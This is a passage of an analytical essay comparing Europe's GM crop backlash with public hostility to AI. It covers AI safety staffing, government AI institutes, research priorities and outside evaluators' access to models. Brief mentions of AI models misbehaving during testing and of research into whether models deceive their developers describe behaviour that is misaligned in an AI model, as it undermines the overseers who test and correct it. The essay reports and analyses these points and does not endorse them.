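Some scientists left, while others, such as Napier at Rothamsted, stayed. It is unknown whether more left than usual, so the evidence for an exodus is only anecdotal.

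### How a shrinking industry can weaken public science

Tester's remark about industry describes a slower loss, which doesn't require anyone to emigrate. If the seed companies have gone, the only employers left for someone with a doctorate in plant genetics are universities and a few public institutes, so a sensible student may choose medical genetics instead. The scientists who remain also have fewer partners to turn a promising plant into a crop that farmers can buy.

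Governments might not notice a loss of independent experts for a decade. Eventually, a regulator needs someone who understands GM crops and doesn't work for the company selling them, and there are fewer such people to ask. The fall in trials by universities and institutes between 2003 and 2007 fits this account but doesn't prove it, since a scientist who gives up field trials may still be available to advise a government.

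If university researchers had left the field, it would have mattered for public trust as well as for science, because they were the experts people were most inclined to believe. In the 2002 Eurobarometer survey, around 70% of Europeans trusted university scientists, around 55% trusted scientists working in industry, and less than half trusted their own government.

### The European Food Safety Authority

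While GM research shrank, the EU built up its public expertise. In 2002, soon after the mad cow disease crisis, it founded the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). EFSA assesses risks, while the European Commission and national governments decide what to allow. This separation partly answered the complaint that the same officials were both promoting biotechnology and vouching for its safety. EFSA relies heavily on outside scientists, who sit on its expert panels.

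Critics soon asked how independent those scientists were. *GMO (In)digest*, a newsletter from the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament, describes a dispute from the spring of 2014. A campaign group had complained that 10 of the 13 members of an EFSA working group had previously promoted the method they were assessing, and that many had links with industry. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU bodies, found EFSA guilty of maladministration for neither investigating the complaint properly nor replying to it. But the working group dealt with toxicology in general, and the ruling was about how EFSA handled the complaint, so it did not show that EFSA's advice on GM crops was wrong.

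In May of that year, national governments nominated two people to EFSA's management board who had ties to the food and farming industries. One of them also sat on the board of an investment company that held shares in firms selling GM crops. The newsletter presents this as industry capture, but also mentions that a scientist from a network critical of GM crops made the list and a candidate from the food industry's umbrella lobby group did not.

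A dispute about an insect-resistant maize called 1507 better illustrates the shortage of independent experts. Testbiotech, a campaign group, examined 92 studies relevant to the maize's risks and judged that only 15 were unlikely to have been affected by industry bias. It may have used a strict definition of bias, but it would be surprising if most research on a company's product had no connection to the company, particularly in Europe, where public researchers had been running fewer and fewer trials. Activists who destroyed those trials probably made regulators more dependent on the companies' own data.

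Better expertise did not end the political dispute either. In May 2014 the French parliament adopted a law banning the cultivation of all GM maize, including varieties the EU might approve in the future, so EFSA's conclusions no longer affected whether French farmers could grow them. A backlash can evidently lead governments to create an expert body and then ignore its advice.

### How many people work on AI safety?

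The most detailed count of people working on AI safety is *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, which adds up the estimated full-time staff of all the organisations its author could identify. It found about 600 people in technical research and 500 in other work, such as policy and advocacy. The author's earlier estimate, for 2022, was about 400 people in total.

These totals depend heavily on who counts as a safety researcher. The 2025 analysis lists 15 technical researchers at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson (2026) counted roughly 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI for her Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. That was 3.4% of the companies' more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI, and two or three were at xAI.

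Olson's figure for OpenAI is therefore more than ten times the one in the 2025 analysis. That analysis counted people advancing the science of AI safety, while Olson's broader count probably includes staff who build safeguards for existing products. Both definitions are reasonable, but stopping a chatbot from giving dangerous advice today may be a very different job from working on how to control a much more capable system.

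The field has grown since these counts, and at the 20% to 30% a year that the 2025 analysis found, it would have about 1,400 people by late 2026. Using Olson's figure for OpenAI would bring the total to nearly 1,600. Philanthropic funding has roughly tripled this year, so the true number could be higher still, but 1,500 to 2,000 seems a reasonable guess.

Companies employ perhaps close to half of technical safety researchers, if Olson's count is right. The rest mostly work for non-profits, universities and government institutes. The field is small enough that losing a hundred experienced people would seriously damage it. A backlash could cause a loss of that size if it led two or three companies to cut their safety teams.

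### The Anthropic resignation of September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in early September 2026, which has drawn more attention than any other departure so far, had nothing to do with threats or public hostility. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). In a long social media post announcing his resignation, he accused the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were racing anyway because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

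Researchers had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings before. This time, two senior safety researchers who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of what he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that employees were more worried the more senior they were.

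Coxon's resignation is poor evidence that a backlash drives experts away. He worked on training models, so his leaving did not shrink the safety workforce much, if at all. And he left because he shared many of the public's worries about AI companies, whereas Tester was leaving a country where many people objected to his kind of work.

It is better evidence that experts can strengthen a backlash. *AISN #81*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), describes how public attention to AI risk surged in the following days and grew further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Unlike the many Europeans who first heard about the risks of GM food from campaigners and newspapers, many people are now hearing about the risks of AI from those who build it.

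### Would a backlash drive people away or draw them in?

There seems to be no survey of AI safety researchers like the British one in which almost half of respondents reported threats over GM crops. The reports of threats against AI companies also don't show how many safety researchers have been threatened, or whether any have left as a result.

The best available evidence on motivation is a July 2026 letter in which, according to Nolan, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers called for tools that could deliberately slow automated AI development. Most signatories were probably not safety researchers, and people who sign letters are more worried than those who don't. Even so, many people were alarmed by the technology and continued to work on it. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) likewise reports that some researchers think safety is falling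 behind as companies race to build more capable systems.

AI safety researchers are harder to discourage than GM scientists were. A plant scientist who thought GM crops were harmless faced critics he believed were mistaken, and he could get away from them by moving to Australia. A researcher who thinks AI might kill everyone already agrees with the most frightened part of the public and can't escape the danger by moving. Unpopularity alone probably wouldn't persuade such a researcher to quit, though threats might.

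Safety researchers might still change employers. If working for an AI company became shameful, some would prefer a university, a non-profit or a government institute. This could increase the number of experts who are independent of the companies, but it would also leave fewer people inside them who could object to a dangerous decision before the public heard about it.

Public concern could also bring newcomers into the field, but its main shortage is of experienced people to supervise them. Applicants are already plentiful, and many of the fellowships that train safety researchers accept fewer than 3% of them. If more students applied out of concern, most would be turned away. A few dozen senior engineers who had grown uneasy about their employers could help a great deal by becoming supervisors.

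More researchers have already turned to AI safety. Its share of papers accepted at the main machine-learning conferences rose from about 1% in 2022 to about 8% in 2026. Most of the recent papers came from people without an obvious link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder. The increase was well under way by 2024, before the fights over data centres became a national issue, so the backlash can't explain most of it. The arrival of ChatGPT and the rapid progress of the models are more likely causes.

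### What experts do governments have now?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, tests leading models before their release and does its own safety research. The British AI minister said in a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), that it has "over a hundred exceptional technical experts". That makes it one of the larger employers of AI safety researchers in the world. It also reports more than £15 million in grants for outside research.

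AISI has no legal powers of its own. The parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that AISI is not a regulator and that its work depends on voluntary cooperation and on attracting talented people. The report lists ten gaps in British AI law, including the lack of any power to halt the deployment of a dangerous model.

Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of a standards agency in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration took "safety" out of the name in June 2025. CAISI also relies on agreements with developers. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024, about a tenth of what the British government provided to start its own institute.

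The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has by far the strongest powers. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, it can demand information from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many worked on other tasks, such as promoting the use of AI.

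Legal powers achieve little without people who can use them. Narayan made this point with an example from the Industrial Revolution. Parliament's early laws to protect children working in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament finally created an inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The AI Office has many more people and far fewer companies to inspect, but an AI model is much harder to inspect than a mill. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* finds that Europe is faltering while the United States and China extend their lead in producing and attracting the best AI researchers, so the EU will struggle to recruit the specialists it needs.

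Pay makes it harder for every government to keep enough experts. In 2025, AISI advertised research jobs at £65,000 to £145,000 a year. The top salary, about $195,000, is within the range Anthropic advertised for an intelligence specialist to monitor threats. But the leading AI companies pay experienced researchers far more, often partly in shares. AISI therefore has to attract people who care about public service or who want to work on problems that companies neglect.

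Tester complained that public plant science suffered when GM companies left, because the companies had given young scientists a reason to enter the field. A backlash against AI could have the opposite effect. AI companies also draw students into the field, but they outbid governments for the best people. If a backlash forced the companies to dismiss staff or reduced the value of their shares, governments could hire experts they cannot afford today. This is an inference, and the advantage might last only a few years. If AI jobs remained scarce, fewer students would train for them, and governments would eventually face the same shortage as the regulators of GM crops.

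### Would a backlash bring money and powers?

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for AISI in October. If each technical expert costs £200,000 a year, including overheads, that would pay for a hundred more for six years. But AISI also has to pay for computing power, so it could not hire nearly that many.

It is less clear that public pressure produced the money. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the funding to pressure on governments after security incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic misbehaved during testing. Narayan acknowledged that people were anxious about their jobs and their children's future. But the British government was funding AISI long before the backlash, and the same package included money for chip design and British AI companies. Public concern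 probably made the increase easier to justify, but the incidents may have mattered more than the protests.

One part of the package shows how hard it is to build expertise independent of the companies. The government is spending £100 million on a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for their models. The credits may be very useful, and they probably cost the companies less than their stated value. But a public laboratory that receives more from two AI companies than from the taxpayer will face the same questions about its independence as EFSA's experts, especially if it has to criticise the models it uses.

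Legal powers have been slower to come, and AISI has so far gained no new ones. In July 2025 a member of parliament asked whether it would get any. In a ministerial answer, *AI Security Institute*, Clark (2025) made no promise and said that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point where people use them. By October 2026 the tone had changed, and Narayan was promising to "legislate wherever necessary". Yet Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found the government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

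Even people who want a stronger AISI disagree about what it should become. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants it to be an independent regulator that can enforce safety standards. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that it should be independent of ministers but should not regulate. Companies may be more open with a tester that can't punish them, and researchers who joined AISI to do science may not want to spend their time preparing legal cases. But a developer can ignore inconvenient findings from a tester that has no enforcement powers.

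One compromise would be to separate roles as the EU does in food safety. AISI could assess models while another body decided what to do about them, so that AISI's researchers could keep working closely with developers. But politicians can still ignore scientific advice for reasons unrelated to safety, as France's ban on GM maize shows. With AI, a government could also err in the opposite direction by ignoring a warning because it wanted economic growth.

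### Would it bring political control and staff losses?

A body inside a government department is exposed to political control even without a backlash. AISI was originally called the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025, well before the protests of 2026, the technology secretary changed its name and restated its purpose in terms of security risks, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's statement *AI Security Institute*. A government alarmed by a backlash could redirect AISI more abruptly, towards whatever dominates the news.

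Members of parliament have also become more demanding. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee complained that AISI had offered it a meeting date during the parliamentary recess, and wrote that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". Such scrutiny is reasonable for a publicly funded body, but preparing for hearings takes senior researchers away from testing models.

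AISI lost its full-time chief technology officer the same month. Jade Leung, who had helped to establish the institute and was also the prime minister's AI adviser, stepped back from both jobs because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She stayed on as vice-chair. Nothing suggests that she stepped back because of politics or hostility, and neither her departure nor Tester's is evidence of a trend. But her case shows how much a young institute can depend on a few people.

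The risk of political control looks greater in the United States. Voters there want more regulation, and the government has begun to respond. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October the president's Super Intelligence Force commissioned an assessment of three risks from AI: threats to cybersecurity, threats to biosecurity, and loss of control of models. It also ordered work on an incident reporting system. CAISI could gain money and influence if it carried out some of this work. But the administration could also give the work to political appointees, particularly if the campaign against safety researchers persuaded officials. CAISI's staff would then have little reason to stay, since many could earn more at the companies they test.

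## Would safety research turn towards what the public fears most?

The GM controversy changed which questions scientists studied, as well as how many scientists studied them. Some of the questions they took up because of critics turned out to be important, while others took years of work and mostly confirmed what scientists already believed.

### Britain's Farm Scale Evaluations

British farmland was losing its wildlife well before GM crops arrived. In *Some personal remarks on the Farm Scale Evaluations of GMHT crops*, Squire, who helped to run the evaluations, explains that farmers had switched to autumn-sown cereals and stronger weedkillers, which left fewer weeds for insects and birds to live on. Broad-leaved weeds probably had their last good chance to set seed in oilseed rape and the other crops that farmers grew between years of cereals. Seed companies wanted to sell weedkiller-resistant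 versions of these crops, which threatened to remove that chance. English Nature, the government's conservation adviser, and the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds were both worried. Squire says that nobody had studied the ecological effects on a large scale, even in countries where farmers already grew the resistant crops.

In 1998 the government agreed to test the GM crops on working farms. Each farmer grew the GM crop on one half of a field, using the weedkiller as the manufacturer recommended, and the ordinary crop on the other half in the usual way. The researchers calculated that they needed 60 to 75 fields per crop to detect an effect despite the weather and the differences between farms. *Dedicated biomass crops can enhance biodiversity in the arable landscape* says they got data from 255 fields. *Transgenic crops take another knock* (Giles, 2005) reports that more than 150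 people worked on the project and counted about a million weeds and two million insects. The government paid £5.9 million over four years for the ecological work and the companies paid for everything else, according to Hansard (2003), the record of the British Parliament. Activists damaged some of the fields, but Squire says the team lost very little data.

| Crop | Fields | What happened in the GM half |
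|---|---|---|
| Beet | 65 | Fewer weeds, which left fewer seeds |
| Spring oilseed rape | 67 | 80% fewer seeds from broad-leaved weeds; fewer butterflies, similar numbers of bees |
| Winter oilseed rape | 65 | Similar number of weeds but more grasses; half as many bees and up to two-thirds fewer butterflies |
| Maize | 58 | More weeds survived and set seed |

The figures for weed seeds come from Scottish Environment LINK's *The State of Scotland's Farmed Environment 2005* (2005).

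GM maize did well in the comparison because farmers were treating ordinary maize with atrazine and related weedkillers, which were so effective that almost any alternative would have left more weeds. The EU was about to withdraw atrazine, so opposition politicians called the comparison invalid. A follow-up paper in *Nature* found that the withdrawal would reduce the GM crop's advantage but not remove it, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (2004).

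In March 2004 the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, announced that Britain would oppose growing the GM beet and rape anywhere in the EU under the weedkiller regime tested. She accepted the maize in principle, on conditions (Hansard (2004)). Three weeks later Bayer, the maize's developer, gave up on growing it in Britain because the conditions made it "economically non viable" (Times Higher Education's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* (2004)).

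People learned at least as much about ordinary farming from the evaluations as they did about GM crops. The damage came from the weedkillers and how farmers used them, not from the inserted genes themselves. Whether farmers grew beet or maize affected wildlife more than whether the variety was GM. Beckett told Parliament that the best and the worst crops for the environment in the trials were both conventional, and that the government had far less control over conventional crops.

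Conservationists raised the question behind this research, while most people cared more about what they were eating. Even so, the research probably happened because the public controversy gave ministers a political reason to pay for it. Farming had changed in much larger ways since the 1970s without anyone running an experiment like this one first.

### The rat-feeding studies

Research into whether GM food harms those who eat it went less well. A Scottish government department had commissioned Árpád Pusztai's experiments as part of a £1.6 million project, and he lost his post over them in 1998. His team fed one group of rats potatoes containing a snowdrop gene for a protein that is toxic to some insects. A second group ate ordinary potatoes, and a third ate ordinary potatoes with the protein added. The rats on GM potatoes developed a thicker stomach lining. Since the added protein alone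 did not have this effect, Pusztai blamed the process of genetic modification. The Royal Society's reviewers replied that he had used too few rats, uncertain diets and the wrong statistics.

In September 2012 the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini published a two-year study of maize NK603, which tolerates the weedkiller Roundup. He reported more tumours and earlier deaths among rats that had eaten the maize or drunk water containing Roundup. But he had divided the rats into 20 groups of ten, whereas international guidelines recommend 50 per group for a cancer study. The strain he used also often develops tumours in old age anyway. The EU's food safety agency, EFSA, gave its verdict in *Séralini et al. study conclusions not supported by data*. The journal retracted the paper in 2013, and another journal republished it the following year.

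Three publicly funded projects then fed GM maize to rats under stricter conditions. *The Scientific Rationale Behind 90-Day Feeding Trial Requests* (Kleter and De Schrijver, 2019) lists their budgets.

| Project | Years | Budget (€ million) | GM maize tested | Longest trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE (EU) | 2012–2015 | 7.8 | MON810 | 1 year |
| G-TwYST (EU) | 2014–2018 | 3.8 | NK603 | 2 years |
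| GMO90+ (France) | 2014–2018 | 3.7 | Both | 6 months |

The projects cost €15.3 million in total, although GRACE also paid for reviews of existing evidence and a public database. None of the projects found that the GM maize harmed the rats.

G-TwYST shows how much effort it takes to repeat a study properly. NK603 did not have EU approval for cultivation, so the researchers grew it in Canada and flew almost 16 tonnes of GM and ordinary maize to Germany. They had to fumigate the store against moths and later sieve the grain because of mice. *Lack of adverse effects in subchronic and chronic toxicity/carcinogenicity studies* (Steinberg, van der Voet and colleagues, 2019) describes a two-year trial with at least 40 male and 40 female rats in each group. The researchers chose a strain that develops fewer spontaneous tumours.

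Since 2013, the EU has required any company seeking approval for a new GM food or feed crop to feed it to rodents for 90 days, even if nothing suggests a danger. This rule was already in draft before Séralini's paper came out, so the paper can't have prompted it. The animal welfare group Eurogroup for Animals was protesting against the draft in June 2012, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Obligatory animal tests for GM food and feed totally unnecessary* (2012). GRACE began that same month (CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*). Séralini's paper was one of the reasons for G-TwYST, and may have made the compulsory test harder to drop. *Challenges and opportunities in the regulatory landscape of genetically modified crops* (2025) attributes the rule to politics, because the European Commission hoped it would help national governments to agree.

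The test could miss a small effect. Toxicologists can give a rat an enormous dose of a pure chemical, but they can't make maize much more than a third or a half of its diet without risking a nutritional imbalance. G-TwYST and GRACE's *Animal Feeding Studies for GMO Risk Assessment* (2018) concludes that such tests add very little unless researchers have a particular danger in mind, and that the EU should stop requiring them for every new crop.

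Most national experts agreed. In a survey of EFSA's network that Kleter and De Schrijver reported on in 2019, experts from 20 countries wanted the test only if there was a specific danger to look for, those from five disagreed, and the position of another six was unclear. Some of the dissenters argued that chemical analysis covers only a limited number of compounds and could miss an unexpected one. They also said that regulators can learn little about one GM crop from a result for another. They were right about that, but an insensitive test with no particular target is a poor way to fill the gap.

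The EU was due to review the requirement by mid-2016. It was still in force in July 2026, when EFSA's experts assessed a soybean that combined two existing modifications. They considered animal studies of the combined soybean unnecessary, but the company had still supplied a 90-day study for each modification, as the rule requires (*Assessment of genetically modified soybean DAS‐44406 × FG72*).

### The Colmar vineyard

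At Colmar, in Alsace, French government scientists tried to let local people help choose the research questions. The scientists wanted to test GM rootstocks that might resist a virus spread by tiny soil worms. A rootstock is the lower part of a grafted vine, and the upper part, which bears the grapes, would not be genetically modified. A first trial in Champagne had ended in 1999 after a satirical newspaper ran an article about "GM bubbles" and the scientists' partners pulled out.

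In 2003 the research centre set up a committee that included winegrowers, consumers, environmentalists and a neighbour. *“Interactive Technology Assessment” and Beyond* (Lemaire, Moneyron and Masson, 2010) describes its first meeting. A winegrower asked whether a worm could pick up a gene from the GM roots and spread it, and the scientist in charge answered that the question made no scientific sense. The head of the centre overruled him and said they would listen to everything and look for research that could provide answers.

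The scientists buried a fine membrane under the plot to keep the worms in, and developed a way to analyse the viruses carried by a single worm. The committee also started a study of whether leaving land fallow could control the disease without GM vines. Organic winegrowers, who had long denied that the disease was a serious problem, asked to join. Early results suggested that some of the plants they used against the disease were helping it spread.

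Some of the committee's other requests were less useful. It had the flower heads removed from all 1,588 vines, though only 70 had GM roots and flowers could grow only from the non-GM parts of the plants. It also chose a grape variety with whitish leaves, which nobody grew in Alsace, to keep the trial visibly separate from local wine. These decisions protected the image of the region's wine but made it harder for the scientists to build on the Champagne results.

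Most committee members opposed GM crops at the start and still opposed them seven years later. After a man sawed the tops off the vines in September 2009, the committee unanimously asked the scientists to continue. The scientists grafted on new tops, but in August 2010, 65 activists pulled up the whole trial.

Lemaire and colleagues worked on the project and naturally present it as a success, but they admit it took a lot of money and staff time, including 200 public meetings and debates, and that other trials may not be able to afford this. Consultation gave them better questions and local allies, but it could not protect the vines from people who had never accepted the committee's right to decide.

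### When is a test worth paying for?

The farm trials and the compulsory rat tests both responded to public controversy, but the farm trials addressed a question whose answer was uncertain and could change a decision. A hypothetical calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that approving a harmless crop brings €10 million in benefits, approving a harmful one costs €50 million, and refusing a crop has no benefit or cost. Suppose also that a perfectly accurate test costs €3 million.

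| | Neglected question | Well-studied question |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm before the test | 30% | 1% |
| Best choice without the test | Refuse: €0 | Approve: €9.4 million on average |
| Average result with the test | €7 million | €9.9 million |
| Value of the test | €7 million | €0.5 million |
| Value after paying for it | €4 million | −€2.5 million |

If the chance of harm is 30%, approving the crop untested would lose €8 million on average (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50), so the regulator would refuse it. With the test, the regulator can approve the crop in the 70% of cases where it is harmless, which is worth €7 million on average. If the chance of harm is only 1%, the regulator would approve the crop anyway, so the test helps only in the rare case that it finds a problem, and is worth €0.5 million on average (0.01 × 50). Real tests also make mistakes, and if this one wrongly flagged one in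 twenty harmless crops as harmful, the lost benefits would cancel almost all of that €0.5 million.

The calculation leaves out reassurance, which could justify a test even if scientists learn little from it. But the rat studies don't seem to have reassured many of the people who doubted GM food. Some of the experts who still wanted a test for every crop in 2019 explained why GRACE and G-TwYST had not changed their minds.

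The GM crop controversy suggests that public pressure would help AI safety research most if it directed researchers to a question that companies have little reason to study, such as what years of talking to chatbots do to children. It would help least if a law made every developer repeat a test that no model was likely to fail. Judging by the rat tests, such a law could last for a decade after most experts had stopped believing in it.

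### What people fear and what safety researchers study

Jobs are near the top of the public's worries about AI. In polling quoted in *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful*, 56% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about jobs, and 57% were highly concerned that AI would leave people less connected to each other. About 43% expected AI to harm them personally, while 24% expected to benefit. Opponents of data centres most often mention water and energy.

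Human extinction ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group in a 2025 poll by Seismic, cited in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Cyberattacks and mass surveillance ranked fairly high. Someone can be frightened of extinction and still worry more about losing their job next year, so a low ranking doesn't mean that people are unconcerned. The poll also predates the surge of attention to AI risk in September 2026.

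Safety researchers' priorities are close to the reverse. The overlap is roughly as follows:

| Public worry | Closest work in AI safety research | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Evaluations of how much work a model can do alone | Small |
| Children | Safeguards, and tests of how chatbots treat young users | Moderate |
| Fraud and cyberattacks | Safeguards against misuse | Large |
| Water and energy | None | None |
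| Loss of control, extinction | Alignment, interpretability and control | Almost complete |

If safety research followed public concern, researchers would spend more time on misuse and AI's effects on children, and less on how to control systems more capable than today's. Some of that would be worthwhile. But many other people already study employment and electricity, while very few know how to study whether a model is deceiving its developers. Moving a few hundred of these specialists to popular subjects would set their current work back considerably, even if the popular subjects mattered more to most voters.

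### Have research agendas already shifted?

Safety research has shifted somewhat, but not much towards jobs or energy. Britain's AI Security Institute took on a security focus when it was renamed, and the assessment the American government commissioned in October 2026 also mainly covers security officials' concerns. But safety researchers were already studying all of these security risks.

A clearer change is that some organisations are putting more effort into persuasion. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups working on extinction risk from AI, had long treated public persuasion as a distraction. Its president, Nate Soares, has now toured to promote a book for general readers and spoken at a protest. Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* says that MATS, a programme that trains young safety researchers, has also begun to direct talent towards building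 a popular movement. The Future of Life Institute's pause of its doctoral fellowships may fit the same pattern.

Frontier developers may be the most likely to change their safety priorities, because a scandal about children would threaten their sales immediately and the distant prospect of losing control of AI would not. They publish too little about their safety teams' budgets to show whether those priorities have changed. Philanthropists are under less pressure. Coefficient Giving, the largest of them, has no customers or voters to please, so the core of the field could keep its present agenda through a long period of public anger, as long as its donors still believed in it. Government programmes would probably shift more easily, as the European Commission's spending on GM safety suggests.

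### Should safety advocates join the popular opposition?

In 2025, before most of the fights over data centres, the AI policy commentator Anton Leicht argued that trying to build a mass movement for AI safety would do more harm than good. He said that arguments about loss of control are too complicated to draw large crowds, so organisers would have to recruit people who are angry about jobs, the environment or technology companies, and those people would then set the movement's goals.

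He also thinks AI safety is unusually hard to campaign for, because the right policy keeps changing. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would now be making an unworkable demand. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying. There is no similar measure of the risk from AI, so a movement could move far from reducing that risk without its members noticing.

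Leicht also worries about credibility. In 2025, 99 American senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, and he believes they did so partly because opposition to the ban looked spontaneous. If safety funders had organised that opposition, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as artificial. He also fears that the public would associate careful researchers with the movement's most extreme members. He would prefer separate groups with narrow causes, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has made progress on laws against child sexual abuse material.

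Transformer, a publication about AI policy, argues the opposite. Its article describes a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 that drew at most a couple of hundred people, mostly white men, some with signs only insiders would understand. It argues that such a movement can't compete with an industry that spends tens of millions of dollars on elections. Because the public already ranks extinction last, safety advocates would lose little by joining people who care about jobs, surveillance or children. Alex McCoy, an organiser quoted in the article, expects Congress to legislate on AI anyway and warns that if the safety movement stays out of politics, "its concerns will be left out".

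Transformer also suggests that political organising could give angry people an alternative to violence. It notes that decades of climate activism have not led to the attacks on oil executives that one might expect. This is plausible but hard to test. The man accused of firebombing Sam Altman's home had spent time in an activist group's online forum, though the group condemned the attack.

*Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful* offers a different reason to welcome hostility. Its author thinks public hostility can restrain unsafe development even if nobody leads the opposition. Whistleblowers are more likely to speak up if they expect a sympathetic hearing. Companies make public promises that investors and activists can later hold them to, as ExxonMobil did when it published reports on climate risk in 2018. Local politicians who want to look tough on AI create a constant risk of new rules,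 which gives companies a reason to avoid mistakes. Public opinion is also better at stopping things than starting them, which the author counts as an advantage for safety.

Public hostility is a disadvantage for research because somebody has to start research, and European opposition to GM crops was very good at stopping trials, including those that tested for harm. The author concedes that hostility could also lead to empty promises or drive development underground. In the comments, one reader objected that many people who dislike AI think talk of superintelligence is just marketing. They might support a ban on a data centre but see no point in studying how to control a superintelligent system.

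The events of 2026 support parts of both Leicht's and Transformer's arguments. A large popular opposition appeared without safety advocates building it, so Leicht's fear of an artificial movement now looks less urgent. But he was right that opposition could drift away from AI safety. The local measures that voters passed in November restrict data centres and do nothing to establish whether AI models are safe. Staying away from protests hasn't protected researchers' reputations, as the Foundation for Freedom Online's attack on METR shows.

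Allying with everyone who dislikes AI would suit a campaign to slow the industry down better than it would suit a research group, which needs people on every side to believe its results. A research group could still work with parents who want independent tests of chatbots, or with banks worried about fraud, because they need some of the same evidence. It has much less to offer a town worried about its water supply.

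## Would outside evaluators gain or lose access to AI models?

Parents and banks can get independent tests of a chatbot fairly easily, because anyone can buy access to one. Outsiders find it much harder to study whether a developer could lose control of its models, since most of the evidence is inside the company. Evaluator access comes in roughly four kinds:

| Access to | What an evaluator can establish | What stays hidden |
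|---|---|---|
| The public product | How the model treats ordinary users, and whether known tricks defeat its safeguards | Newer models that the company already uses internally |
| An unreleased model | Whether it has dangerous abilities, while the company can still delay the release | How the company trained it and uses it |
| A model without safeguards | The most it could do for someone who got past the safeguards | How well the safeguards work |
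| Internal records | Whether the company's public claims match its own data | Anything that nobody wrote down |

Testing a model without safeguards can reveal abilities that its refusals hide. If a model refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, a tester can't tell whether it could do so without the safeguards. This matters because somebody may find a way around the refusal, or steal the model and train it to stop refusing.

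An evaluator may have only one kind of access, and may not be free to publish what it finds. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the non-profit evaluator METR, based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but removed nothing.

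### Seed licences and the 2009 protest

Scientists who wanted to study GM crops had the same two problems. American farmers who bought GM seed had to sign an agreement that let them grow it but prohibited research. A university scientist therefore needed the seed company's permission to run an experiment, and the company could ask for a say over publication, as Hilbeck and colleagues later complained.

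In February 2009, 26 university scientists who specialised in maize insects protested to the Environmental Protection Agency that the agreements made truly independent research legally impossible on many important questions. The agency regulates the insecticide in Bt maize and relied on outside scientists for advice on how quickly insects would become resistant. The 26 kept their names out of the public record because almost all of them needed the companies' cooperation for their work.

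The protest partly succeeded. The American Seed Trade Association drew up principles that would let public scientists study seed already on sale without asking permission for each experiment, and companies signed general agreements with universities. But the principles were voluntary and did not cover seed still in development. This is like giving outside evaluators access only to AI models that have already been released.

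This happened in the United States without anything like Europe's backlash, and many of the 26 scientists worked with the companies. They had influence because the regulator needed their advice and the press took an interest. This suggests that public anger about AI would widen outside evaluators' access most if regulators came to depend on their evidence.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's 2026 investigation at Anthropic went much further than testing a finished model. METR wanted to know whether the company was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from using AI to do the research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test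 scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They also saw forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. Scores on Anthropic's main index of ability had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, but including other developers' models reduced that estimate to 1.4 times.

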